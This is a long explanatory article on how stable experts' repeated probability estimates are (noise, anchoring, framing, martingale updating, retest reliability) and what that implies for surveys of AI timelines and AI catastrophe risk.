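# How stable expert probability estimates are when experts are asked again, and what this means for AI timelines and risk

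## What stability in a probability estimate means

An expert's estimate of a probability or date is stable if the expert gives about the same answer when asked again. Governments, companies and charities often use such estimates to plan and budget for possible future events, such as a pandemic, a financial crisis or the arrival of machines that can do every human job. Since 2016, surveys have repeatedly asked artificial intelligence (AI) researchers when machines will match human workers and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and the answers have shifted from one survey to the next.

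An expert might put the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 5% one year and at 12% the next. If the expert learned something in between, such as what a new system can do or how a safety test turned out, the change is a sign of good judgment. The passage of time can also justify a change by itself. A year later, there is slightly less time for extinction to happen before 2100, and a question about "the next ten years" covers a different ten years each time a survey repeats it. Probability theory limits how far new information or the passage of time should move a careful person's estimate.

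Another explanation for a changed estimate is occasion noise, random variation in one person's judgments of the same case from one time to another. The term comes from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, gives the example of a judge whose judgments of the same case differ a little depending on whether the judge is tired, hurried or rested. In a starker case from The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, a fingerprint analyst looks at the same print twice, with no other information, and calls it a match once and inconclusive the other time.

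The question may also have changed. If the first survey asked about extinction and the second about "extinction or severe disempowerment", the second covered more outcomes, so a higher answer is correct. If the second asked about the same outcome in different words or on a different answer scale, any resulting difference is a framing effect.

Own-anchoring usually makes people change their estimates too little. It happens when a person's earlier estimate influences their later one more than the evidence behind it justifies. For example, an expert who remembers saying 5% last year might adjust from that number, when someone with the same evidence and no earlier number to defend might have said 20%. An estimate that barely changes is therefore weak evidence that the expert's information barely changed.

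Several of these causes can act at once, and researchers cannot tell from one person's two estimates how much each contributed. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, call it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate random from systematic error in forecasts of a single event. To tell the causes apart, researchers need many judgments and control over how they ask for them.

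### Elicitation, anchoring and framing

Elicitation means asking a person for a probability or a date using a set procedure. The procedure can specify the wording, the order of the questions, the answer scale and whether experts see their earlier answers. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) explains why these details matter, partly through small experiments on people who attended training courses in elicitation.

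One experiment tested anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. O'Hagan told participants that 18.8 million people in England and Wales had given a census answer other than "Christian", and asked for the probability that more than 8 million of them were Muslim and the probability that more than 2 million were. A randomly chosen half saw the 8 million question first, and on average they gave higher probabilities for both questions than those who saw the 2 million question first. About 90 people answered each version, over ten courses, and the pattern failed on only one question in one course. The questioner supplied the anchor in this experiment, but O'Hagan describes the standard case as two successive judgments of related quantities, where the first judgment anchors the second. An expert who answers the same survey twice is in much the same position.

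The choice of answer categories can produce a framing effect. O'Hagan asked another group to spread their probability over a list of ranges for the number of medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. When the list ended with "less than 60", that range received 7.7% on average. When the list split that range into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50", the two parts together received 10.4%. The sample was small, but the increase fits older findings that people spread probability fairly evenly over the categories they see.

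Survey designers can measure such effects by giving different versions of a question to random halves of a sample. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) did this for every question about timing in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that an event would happen by given years (fixed-years questions). The other half estimated the years by which the event would reach given probabilities (fixed-probabilities questions). Because the halves were random, a large gap between their answers has to come from the question.

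Even when a question is perfectly worded, an expert still has to turn a vague sense of likelihood into a number. O'Hagan had course participants estimate the length of a taxi ride to Heathrow airport. Some first gave an upper limit they were 95% confident in, and others first gave one they were "almost sure" of. Both groups' limits averaged about 90 minutes. O'Hagan explains this by saying that people think of a range that is "very likely" to be enough, and that this phrase does not correspond to any exact percentage. If so, an expert whose beliefs haven't changed could plausibly report 5% on one day and 8% on another.

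### Reliability and accuracy

Test-retest reliability is how closely a person's second answer to a question matches their first when nothing relevant has changed. It is hard to measure because people who are asked again after a week may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes their estimates look more stable than they are. Waiting a year makes this less likely, but by then relevant circumstances have changed.

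A highly reliable estimate can still be inaccurate, because a person can give the same wrong number every time. Satopää and colleagues use a coin game that illustrates the difference between reliability and accuracy. In each round, a researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability that both flips come up heads. With no further information, the right answer is 25%. Suppose the researcher asks three forecasters twice in every round.

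The informed forecaster hears the true result of the first flip between the two answers, and moves to 0% after tails or 50% after heads. The misled forecaster hears the result of an unrelated flip, takes it for the real one, and makes exactly the same moves. The biased forecaster hears nothing, but believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so says 36% (0.6 × 0.6) both times. Their accuracy can be compared with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for two heads and 0 for anything else. Lower scores are better, and these are the averages over many rounds:

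| Forecaster | First answer | Second answer | Score of first answer | Score of second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 25% | 0% or 50% | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| Misled | 25% | 0% or 50% | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| Biased | 36% | 36% | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The biased forecaster is the only one who never changes an answer, and is wrong every time. Revising made the informed forecaster better and the misled one worse, but telling them apart requires knowing many outcomes, because their answers alone look identical. In the terms of Satopää and colleagues, the informed forecaster's variation reflects information because it moves with the outcome, while the misled forecaster's variation is noise because it does not.

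Unreliability, however, is evidence of inaccuracy. If an expert gives 5% and 12% on the same evidence, at least one estimate is wrong.

Calibration is another property, easily confused with test-retest reliability because it is also called reliability. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call a forecaster "calibrated or reliable" if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% come true. Reliability in this sense compares forecasts with events, whereas test-retest reliability compares a person's answers with each other. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Someone who says 25% in every round of the coin game is perfectly calibrated but does worse than the informed forecaster.

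Checking calibration also takes a lot of data. Dimitriadis and colleagues checked 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, by the usual method of sorting forecasts into bins by probability and counting how often it rained in each. The results changed drastically when they used nine or eleven bins instead of ten. This method can't check the calibration of an expert who gives only one probability for one event in 2100.

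### Asking the same people or new ones

Most published figures from expert surveys are medians or averages of a whole group, which can stay stable even when individual members change their answers. Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, distinguish net change, which is the movement of the total, from gross change, which counts every individual who moved. A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a new sample each time, so it measures only net change. A panel surveys the same people each time, so researchers can match each person's answers and measure both.

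A hypothetical example with five experts shows how much information can be lost. Each expert estimates the probability of the same catastrophe once a year for two years, and expert C's estimate rises from 5% to 12%.

| Expert | First year | Second year | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | +4 |
| B | 2% | 1% | −1 |
| C | 5% | 12% | +7 |
| D | 12% | 2% | −10 |
| E | 20% | 20% | 0 |
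| **Median** | **5%** | **5%** | **0** |

Four of the five experts changed their answer between the two years, and the average expert moved by 4.4 points, more than half the mean estimate. But the median stayed at 5% and the mean at 8%, because the list of answers was the same in both years, in a different order. Without names attached to the answers, a reader couldn't tell that anyone had changed theirs.

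The median can also change when nobody changes their mind. Suppose A and B ignore the second survey, and two new experts, who have always believed 10% and 15%, take their place. The answers are now 5%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 20%, so the median has risen from 5% to 12%. Large random samples make this less likely, but they do not help if the kind of person who responds has changed.

Researchers often express test-retest reliability as a correlation, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between the two sets of answers and 0 means no linear relation. For the five experts the correlation is 0.67, but it falls to −0.12 without E, whose estimate is high in both years. A correlation also ignores any shift that everyone shares. If all five had doubled their estimates, it would be 1. It is therefore worth also reporting how much each expert's estimate changed.

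Panels also have drawbacks. People drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Datta and colleagues also describe a common technique in which interviewers remind respondents what they said last time. This helps people remember when they had an operation or changed jobs, but it can anchor a new probability estimate to the old one.

### Why estimates about AI are hard to check

Much of the material on AI comes from three projects. The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying people who publish in leading AI venues. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to the earlier ones. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in earlier tournaments) spent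 four months estimating catastrophic risks and giving each other reasons for their estimates, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues present in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has collected forecasts from experts and superforecasters about once a month since 2025.

LEAP is a panel, whereas ESPAI is a repeated cross-section. Panels are rare in this field, although the 2019 survey that Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* went back to respondents from 2016. Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in LEAP forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to uncertainty within each expert. This within-expert uncertainty is the width of the range a person gives at one sitting. It doesn't measure instability, because an expert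 could give the same very wide range every month.

Nobody can yet say who is right on most of the important questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have known outcomes and that the next group resolves in 2030. Many of the risk questions run to 2100, and nobody would be left to score the extinction question if extinction happened. The institute also looked for indirect evidence by testing whether people who did well on the short-term questions held different views of the long-term risks, but the correlations were all close to zero. Repeating a question takes only weeks or months, so researchers can study the consistency of these estimates long before they can study their accuracy.

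The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Questions like this can't resolve "no" until their deadline, so any that resolve early will resolve "yes". Early results will therefore make forecasters who gave low probabilities look worse than they may eventually prove to be.

Other questions have no clear outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), artificial general intelligence counts as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. This is practical, but it means that panelists are partly predicting each other's opinions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), objects to a related LEAP question, which asked what percentage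 of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The objection is sound, since a respondent could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. If that respondent said 30% a year later, they might have changed their mind only about the other panelists.

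## How much an estimate should change in theory

If an expert puts a risk at 5% today but expects, on average, to put it at 8% after another year of evidence, the expert should say 8% now. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, today's estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence of numbers with this property a martingale.

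The rule concerns the average revision, though people often mistake it for a rule about direction. A rational forecaster may know which way the next revision will probably go, but if a rise is more likely than a fall, the possible fall must be larger on average, and vice versa. In a 2023 essay on AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone about to open a newspaper that will settle who won an election. They are 99% sure that one candidate won, so they should be 99% sure that their estimate will rise. But it can rise by only one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99).

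Carlsmith uses the rule to check estimates of AI risk for consistency. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a coming AI model will be frighteningly capable, and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). Carlsmith thinks one of his own published numbers failed this kind of check. He had put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant AI systems would be developed by then at 65%, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such systems existed. On reflection, he expected to be more worried than that when he saw them.

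The rule also limits large increases. Because a probability can't go below zero, the chance that an estimate will ever grow x-fold is at most one in x. An expert at 5% should see at most a 42% chance (5/12) of ever reaching 12%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. A move from 5% to 12% is therefore unremarkable, but an expert who goes from 0.1% to 10% should have been at least 99% sure that this would never happen.

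Within these limits, a low estimate can still be more likely to rise than to fall. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger is 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead and thinks that one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. There will probably be no sign, and the estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive, and will probably turn out safe, is in a similar position and should expect to get somewhat more worried before getting less worried. The missing sign would not justify a jump to 50%, however.

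### When people should distrust their future estimates

Philosophers call a version of this rule the Reflection principle. Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984, and under it people should treat their future selves as experts. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, notes that for a Bayesian the principle is a special case of the martingale property. For anyone else it can fail badly, and Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects the counterexamples. Someone about to take a drug that will make them 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms should not become 99% sure now. Similarly, a diner eating spaghetti may know that they will later forget the meal and put the chance that they had spaghetti at 10%, because they eat it on 10% of evenings, but they should not adopt that estimate while eating it.

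Briggs concludes that Reflection applies only to people who are certain that they will update properly on true evidence. Most people have some doubt about this, and the more they doubt it, the further they may depart from the rule. A common argument for Reflection is that someone who violates it will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Briggs replies that accepting these bets shows only self-doubt, whereas accepting similar bets because one plans to update wrongly shows a real inconsistency.

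Experts may well expect tiredness or deference to their earlier answer to distort their next one. An expert who foresees this has no reason to adopt the distorted answer now. The martingale property therefore describes how estimates would move if people processed evidence perfectly, and departures from it show that other factors also move them.

### How much total movement to expect

The martingale property also determines how large revisions should be on average. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement by summing the squared changes in a probability p. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They prove that a Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

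The proof starts with a single revision from p to q, where the movement is (q − p)² and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the fall from the movement leaves (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster already knows p, and by the martingale property the average q equals p, so the average of this expression is zero. The same is true of every later revision, so the total movement and the total fall in uncertainty are equal on average.

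An estimate of 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the forecaster will eventually learn the outcome, uncertainty must end at zero, so the expected total movement is 0.09 however the evidence arrives. The table compares a forecaster who learns the outcome all at once with one who gets an interim report that is equally likely to rule the event out or double its probability.

| Evidence | Path of the estimate | Chance of this path | Total squared movement |
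|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10% → 0% | 90% | 0.01 |
| All at once | 10% → 100% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Two steps | 10% → 0% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Two steps | 10% → 20% → 0% | 40% | 0.05 |
| Two steps | 10% → 20% → 100% | 10% | 0.65 |

The probability-weighted average across the paths is 0.09 in both cases. Most of this comes from the rare path on which the event happens, so the typical forecaster who starts at 10% will move much less than the average.

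A change of one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squared changes, so a forecaster who always moved one point at a time would need 900 revisions, on average, to get from 10% to either 0% or 100%. The forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* treats the probability of an AI catastrophe as this kind of random walk. A commenter agreed with the conclusion but saw no reason why events should unfold like a random walk. The objection is fair, because theory fixes only the expected total, and the whole 0.09 could come from one week after decades of almost no change.

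Forecasts of dates need a different calculation. Augenblick and Rabin show that there is no general limit on how much a person's expected value for a quantity, such as the year of an invention, can rationally change. Calculating a limit requires knowing how uncertain the person is, because the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in variance. If an expert's distribution for the year has a standard deviation of 20 years, its variance is 400. The expert should then expect squared revisions that add up to 400 by the time the event happens, as sixteen revisions of five years would. By that standard, a five-year shift between two surveys is small. However, the result applies to the mean of an expert's distribution, and surveys of AI timelines usually report medians.

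### Testing real forecasts

A single record of forecasts can rarely show that someone is irrational. For a question that starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a Bayesian's total movement should average 0.09 and will exceed 1.64 at most 5% of the time. An expert who swung between 10% and 20% at every survey would need 165 swings to pass that threshold. The true threshold is probably lower, because their formula allows for the worst case. For a question that starts at 50%, the formula gives 2.69, but their numerical work suggests about 1.31. Even so, an expert making swings of that size can't come close in two or three surveys.

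Too little movement is even harder to detect. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe. The chance of a gaffe is the same each day, and the politician has a 50% chance of getting through all 100 days without one. If no gaffe occurs, a perfect forecaster's estimate rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, with a total squared movement of about 0.003. The expected total was 0.25, because it also includes the cases where a gaffe sends the estimate straight to zero. An expert whose estimate has barely changed for years might therefore be ignoring the evidence or waiting for an event that hasn't happened.

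Averages over many records are more informative. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty should average zero for any mix of questions, so researchers can test whether the observed average is too far from zero to be due to chance. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 34 questions that start at 10% and have known outcomes. Economists' and tournament forecasters' records are long enough for such tests.

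The test also needs independent records, which is a problem for surveys about AI. A thousand researchers asked about the same catastrophe all respond to the same news. If something alarming moves them all from 5% to 12%, each one's squared movement is 0.0049, while their uncertainty rises from 0.0475 to 0.1056. The group then shows far too much movement for the uncertainty it resolved, even if every researcher is a perfect Bayesian.

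When the average differs from zero, its sign is a clue to the cause. In the models that Augenblick and Rabin study, people who overreact to new evidence or neglect their earlier information move their estimates too much, and people who underreact or hold on to their first view move them too little. The same person can do both. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in experiments and in betting and financial markets. Experts who follow AI news could therefore revise too much from week to week and too little after a real breakthrough.

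Passing the test is weak evidence of good judgment. Someone who never sees half the relevant evidence, but updates correctly on the rest, will pass. So will someone who updates consistently from mistaken beliefs about the world, unless researchers can add the real outcomes to the record. The test also cannot detect an error in a revision that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

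### How the passage of time moves estimates

Suppose an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year. The average wait is 20 years, and after a decade without the event, the average remaining wait is still 20 years. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains in its background on survival analysis that only a constant chance is memoryless in this way. The table shows the case of an expert who believes in the 5% chance throughout and sees nothing happen.

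| Year of the survey | Expected year of the event | Probability by 2046 | Probability within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2046 | 64% | 64% |
| 2031 | 2051 | 54% | 64% |
| 2036 | 2056 | 40% | 64% |
| 2041 | 2061 | 23% | 64% |

This expert hasn't changed their mind, but two of the three answers change at every survey. The drift is predictable but still satisfies the martingale property. Each year, there is a 95% chance that the expected date will move one year later and a 5% chance that the event will happen, which moves the date 19 years earlier, so the average change is zero.

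An expert who gives the same calendar date each time is predicting a shorter wait each time. Someone who said 2046 in 2026 and says it again in 2036 has cut the expected wait from 20 years to 10, which doubles the implied yearly chance from 5% to 10%. Similarly, an expert who still gives a 64% probability of an event by 2046 as the years pass must have come to think the event is more likely in each remaining year.

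These conclusions assume that the chance is constant, and many experts may have something else in mind. If an expert thinks of advanced AI as a construction project with a known amount of work left, and the work goes to plan, the estimated date should not change. If the yearly chance is unknown, each year without the event is also evidence that the chance is low. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains a model of this kind by the researcher Tom Davidson. By 2021, 65 years had passed without advanced AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which launched AI as a field. Laplace's rule of succession, the simplest formula for such cases, then gives a 1 in 67 chance of success in the next year and a median wait of 66 years. After ten more years without success, the median wait is 76 years, so the median date moves two years later for every year that passes.

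Davidson also considers other definitions of a trial, such as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. When computing power grows quickly, a year contains many trials, and the chance per year can rise even though each failure lowers the chance per trial. If a survey finds the same median date as one five years earlier, the experts may have become more optimistic about the speed of AI progress, or they may not have changed their minds. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the experts how they think the chance changes over time.

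### Models of random variation

The simplest model of a noisy judge treats each answer as a true score T plus a random error e. The true score is the average of the answers the person would give if they could be asked many times, each time with a fresh mind. If the error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 7 points. With normally distributed errors, roughly one pair of answers in three will differ by 7 points or more, the size of a change from 5% to 12%, even if the person has learned nothing in between.

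In this model, test-retest reliability is the variance of T across people divided by the sum of the variances of T and e. If the two variances are equal, the correlation between first and second answers is 0.50. Reliability therefore depends on how much views differ within the group as well as on each person's noise. The same people look more reliable in a group with widely different views, because their errors are small compared with the group's disagreements.

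Random errors also distort calibration. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) tried to explain why some studies found people too cautious with probabilities while others found them overconfident. They showed that accurate judgments with random error added can produce both results from the same data. Suppose a forecaster correctly judges half of a set of events to be 90% likely and the other half 10% likely, but reports the other number one time in eight. Only 80% of the events reported at 90% happen (7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10%), which looks like overconfidence. But the events that really are 90% likely get an average report of 80%, which looks like excessive caution.

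So a person can seem overconfident without any tendency to exaggerate. Harvey (1997) objects that "overconfidence" in this account means something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection has force, because even if noise can produce the pattern, it may not have produced all of it. Repeated answers could help settle the matter in a particular case. Averaging several independent answers from each person removes most of the random error, so any overconfidence that remains must have another source.

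The true-score model has a defect near the ends of the scale, because an expert whose true score is 2% can't give an estimate that is 5 points too low. Two newer models avoid this by deriving the noise from how people might form a probability. Both assume that a person asked about the chance of rain recalls or imagines a small number N of similar days and counts how many were rainy. The answer varies because different days come to mind each time.

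In the "probability theory plus noise" model, the person also misreads each remembered day with a small probability d, counting a dry day as rainy or the reverse. In the Bayesian sampler, the person counts correctly but then moves the result toward 50% to allow for the small sample, so someone who recalls six dry days and no rainy ones won't conclude that rain is impossible. Both models predict the same average answer, m = (1 − 2d)p + d, where p is the probability in the person's mind. In the Bayesian sampler, d measures the strength of the adjustment instead of the chance of a misreading.

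*A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the models by the variance of repeated answers. If memories are misread, the variance is m(1 − m)/N. Under the Bayesian sampler it is smaller, (m(1 − m) − d(1 − d))/N, because the adjustment shifts the average without adding randomness. The next table gives the standard deviations for N = 6 and d = 4%, alongside a true-score model with an arbitrary constant error of 10 points.

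| Average answer | True score plus error | Probability theory plus noise | Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points | 8.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 12.2 points | 9.3 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 20.4 points | 18.8 points |

In four experiments, Sundh and colleagues asked people to judge the probability of English weather or of future events such as an early general election, with each question repeated three times. Answers varied most near the middle of the scale, which both sampling models predict but the constant-error model does not. The detailed pattern favored the Bayesian sampler in every experiment, with estimated sample sizes of about three to seven instances. The evidence is much stronger for groups than for individuals. Only 76 of the 323 participants individually showed clear evidence of the adjustment that distinguishes the Bayesian sampler, though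 the researchers expected this with so few repetitions.

These models may not apply well to experts on rare catastrophes. With six instances and a 4% adjustment, the Bayesian sampler cannot produce an answer below 4%, but Carlsmith cites a skeptic who put the risk from AI at 0.00002%. Counting remembered cases would not give such a low number, so the skeptic must have used another method, such as multiplying the probabilities of several steps. The general pattern still suggests caution about low estimates that seem stable. If answers average 5% with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, one answer can easily be double another.

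Noise also affects the tests of rational updating. Augenblick and Rabin show that reporting errors add twice their variance to the excess movement at each revision. This hardly matters in their main simulation, where a forecaster starts at 50% and receives 20 strong signals. Even if 95% of the reports from a true belief of 50% fall within a band 20 points wide, total movement is only 8% too high. Noise matters more when beliefs change slowly. For an expert who stays near 10%, errors with a standard deviation of 3 points add 0.0018 per revision. After 50 surveys, noise alone has added 0.09, which is as much movement as the expert should expect from learning the final answer.

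Noise can also look like overreaction. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the martingale property to language models, using forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The score is the slope of a line that predicts each revision from the estimate before it. A rational forecaster has a slope of zero, while a positive slope means that high estimates tend to go higher and low ones lower. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests AI agents in the same way, notes that an answer that is too high by chance makes the revision before it too high and the revision after it too low. The slope then turns negative, which researchers would normally read as overreaction.

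### When the second answer depends on the first

So far, the errors in a person's two answers have been treated as independent. Own-anchoring breaks this assumption, and a small model shows how much this matters. An expert's first answer is T + e1. A year later, with nothing relevant changed, a fresh answer would be T + e2. But the expert remembers the first answer and reports the average of the two, T + (e1 + e2)/2. Let T, e1 and e2 be independent, each with a variance of 1.

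If the expert reported the fresh answer, the retest correlation would be 0.50, as before. With anchoring, both answers contain e1. Their covariance is 1.5, the variance of the first answer is 2 and the variance of the second is 1.5, so the correlation is 1.5 / √(2 × 1.5), or 0.87. The expert has become no better at judging the question. But a reader who assumed the two answers were independent would infer an error variance of only 0.15, less than a sixth of the first answer's true error variance.

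Anchoring makes the second answer more accurate than a fresh one in this case, because the average of two independent errors has half the variance of one. But if new evidence should move the expert from 10% to 20%, the expert will report 15% on average, because half of the second answer still comes from the first. In this model, the anchored answer has a lower expected squared error as long as the real change is less than about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 5 percentage points, anchoring helps for changes of up to about 7 points.

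The retest correlation barely reflects this drawback of anchoring. If the same news should move every expert by the same amount, anchoring halves the reported shift but leaves the correlation at 0.87. Suppose instead that the evidence moves each expert's true score by a different amount, independent of everything else and again with a variance of 1. Fresh answers would then correlate with the first ones at 0.41, correctly indicating that many experts had changed their minds, while anchored answers would still correlate at 0.80.

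Repeated surveys can also reveal anchoring because it makes revisions predictable. If the expert who should have moved from 10% to 20% keeps averaging each fresh judgment with the last reported answer, the reports will on average run 10%, 15%, 17.5%, 18.75% and so on. Each increase can be predicted from the earlier reports, which violates the martingale property. But random errors can hide this pattern by pushing successive revisions in opposite directions. Random errors and anchoring can also cancel out in Augenblick and Rabin's test, because noise adds to the movement that anchoring reduces. The gradual rise to 20% produces only a third of the squared movement of a single jump.

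A high retest correlation by itself is no evidence of good judgment, because anchoring on earlier answers can produce one even when the errors are large. To rule out anchoring, researchers need some answers that earlier answers could not have influenced.

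## Professionals who judge the same case twice

Researchers can largely prevent a professional's first answer from influencing the second by hiding repeated cases among many others. A physician who works through hundreds of patient files is unlikely to notice that some are copies. The copies contain the same information as the originals, so new evidence can't explain a different answer, and most of the difference is occasion noise.

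*A Review and Analysis of Research on the Test-Retest Reliability of Professional Judgment* (Ashton, 2000, *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*) covers only studies of professionals whose experimental task resembled their everyday work. In some studies the professionals judged the repeated cases within a single session, and in others they did the task again between a few days and several months later. Most of the studies came from four areas: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources management, and business. Average reliability differed between areas and between the two kinds of repeat, but the studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

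Ashton's average correlation between first and second answers was 0.78 across all areas and 0.73 in medicine. Both figures appear in a later analysis of how accurately people judge, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013). Kaufmann and colleagues needed such figures to correct their own results for random error. They had no average for education or psychology, so they assumed 0.90, which they acknowledge was probably too high.

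### What a correlation of 0.78 means

Retest studies of professionals usually calculate the correlation between first and second judgments across cases, which measures whether the cases that got high numbers the first time also got high numbers the second time. Suppose a physician's probabilities for different patients have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and a reliability of 0.78. Random error then makes up 22% of the variance, so the error has a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the errors are normally distributed, half of the patients judged twice will get answers that differ by more than 11 points.

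This physician would look less reliable in a ward where the patients are alike, just as people look less reliable in a group with similar views. If the underlying judgments had a standard deviation of only 10 points and the random error stayed the same, reliability would fall to 0.42. A reliability of 0.78 for a varied set of patients therefore can't be applied directly to a survey that asks many experts about one event.

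Random error also limits accuracy. In the true-score model, a judge's correlation with the outcomes can't exceed the square root of the judge's reliability, so a reliability of 0.78 allows at most 0.88. In the 49 judgment tasks that Kaufmann and colleagues analyzed, the average correlation was only 0.39, far below this limit. If reliability in these tasks is about 0.78, removing all the random error would raise the average correlation to 0.44 (0.39/0.88).

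A different method gives a similar answer. Researchers can fit a formula to a judge's answers, for example by working out how much weight a physician gives to each symptom. The formula copies the physician's usual reasoning but always gives the same answer to the same case. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues analyzed, such formulas correlated with outcomes at 0.46, slightly better than the people they copied. After correcting for measurement error and other problems, Kaufmann and colleagues put the advantage much higher, at 0.23, but that figure compares the formulas' corrected accuracy (0.62) with the people's uncorrected accuracy. With both corrected, the advantage is 0.17. On either calculation, most of the inaccuracy comes from systematic mistakes or from outcomes that the available information couldn't predict.

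### Physicians and software developers

In some retest studies, experts give probabilities. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Levi in which nine nuclear medicine specialists judged how likely patients were to have significant coronary artery disease. They saw 280 cases, each described by five pieces of information, and 60 repeats. Levi could check their answers against angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. Kaufmann and colleagues list a correlation of 0.47 for this study, but it appears to measure accuracy against the angiograms, not agreement between first and second answers.

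The design suits probabilities because it lets researchers measure consistency and accuracy separately. Wallsten and Budescu (1983), in *State of the Art—Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, had recommended evaluating probability judgments this way, using the concepts psychologists apply to any other measurement.

Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007), in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, asked seven experienced software developers how many hours they would need for various changes to a database system. The developers came to three half-day sessions about a month apart and estimated 20 tasks in each. Six tasks came up twice, always in different sessions, and the paper gives figures for every pair of answers. The other 48 tasks appeared only once, to make the repeats hard to spot.

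The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.7, close to Ashton's average, but the differences were large. The larger of a developer's two estimates was on average 71% higher than the smaller, with a median of 50%. In 15 of the 42 pairs, one estimate was at least twice the other. The table shows the answers for the task with the longest estimates.

| Developer | First estimate (hours) | Second estimate (hours) | Larger divided by smaller |
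|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | 1.1 |
| **Mean** | **23.7** | **22.1** | **1.8** |

Across all six tasks, 18 estimates rose between sessions, 17 fell and 7 stayed the same. If the developers had learned something in between, or become more cautious, their estimates should have moved mostly in one direction. The individual changes added up to 195 hours, counting increases and decreases alike. Because they nearly cancelled out, the total rose only from 411 hours to 416, which on its own would make the developers look extremely consistent.

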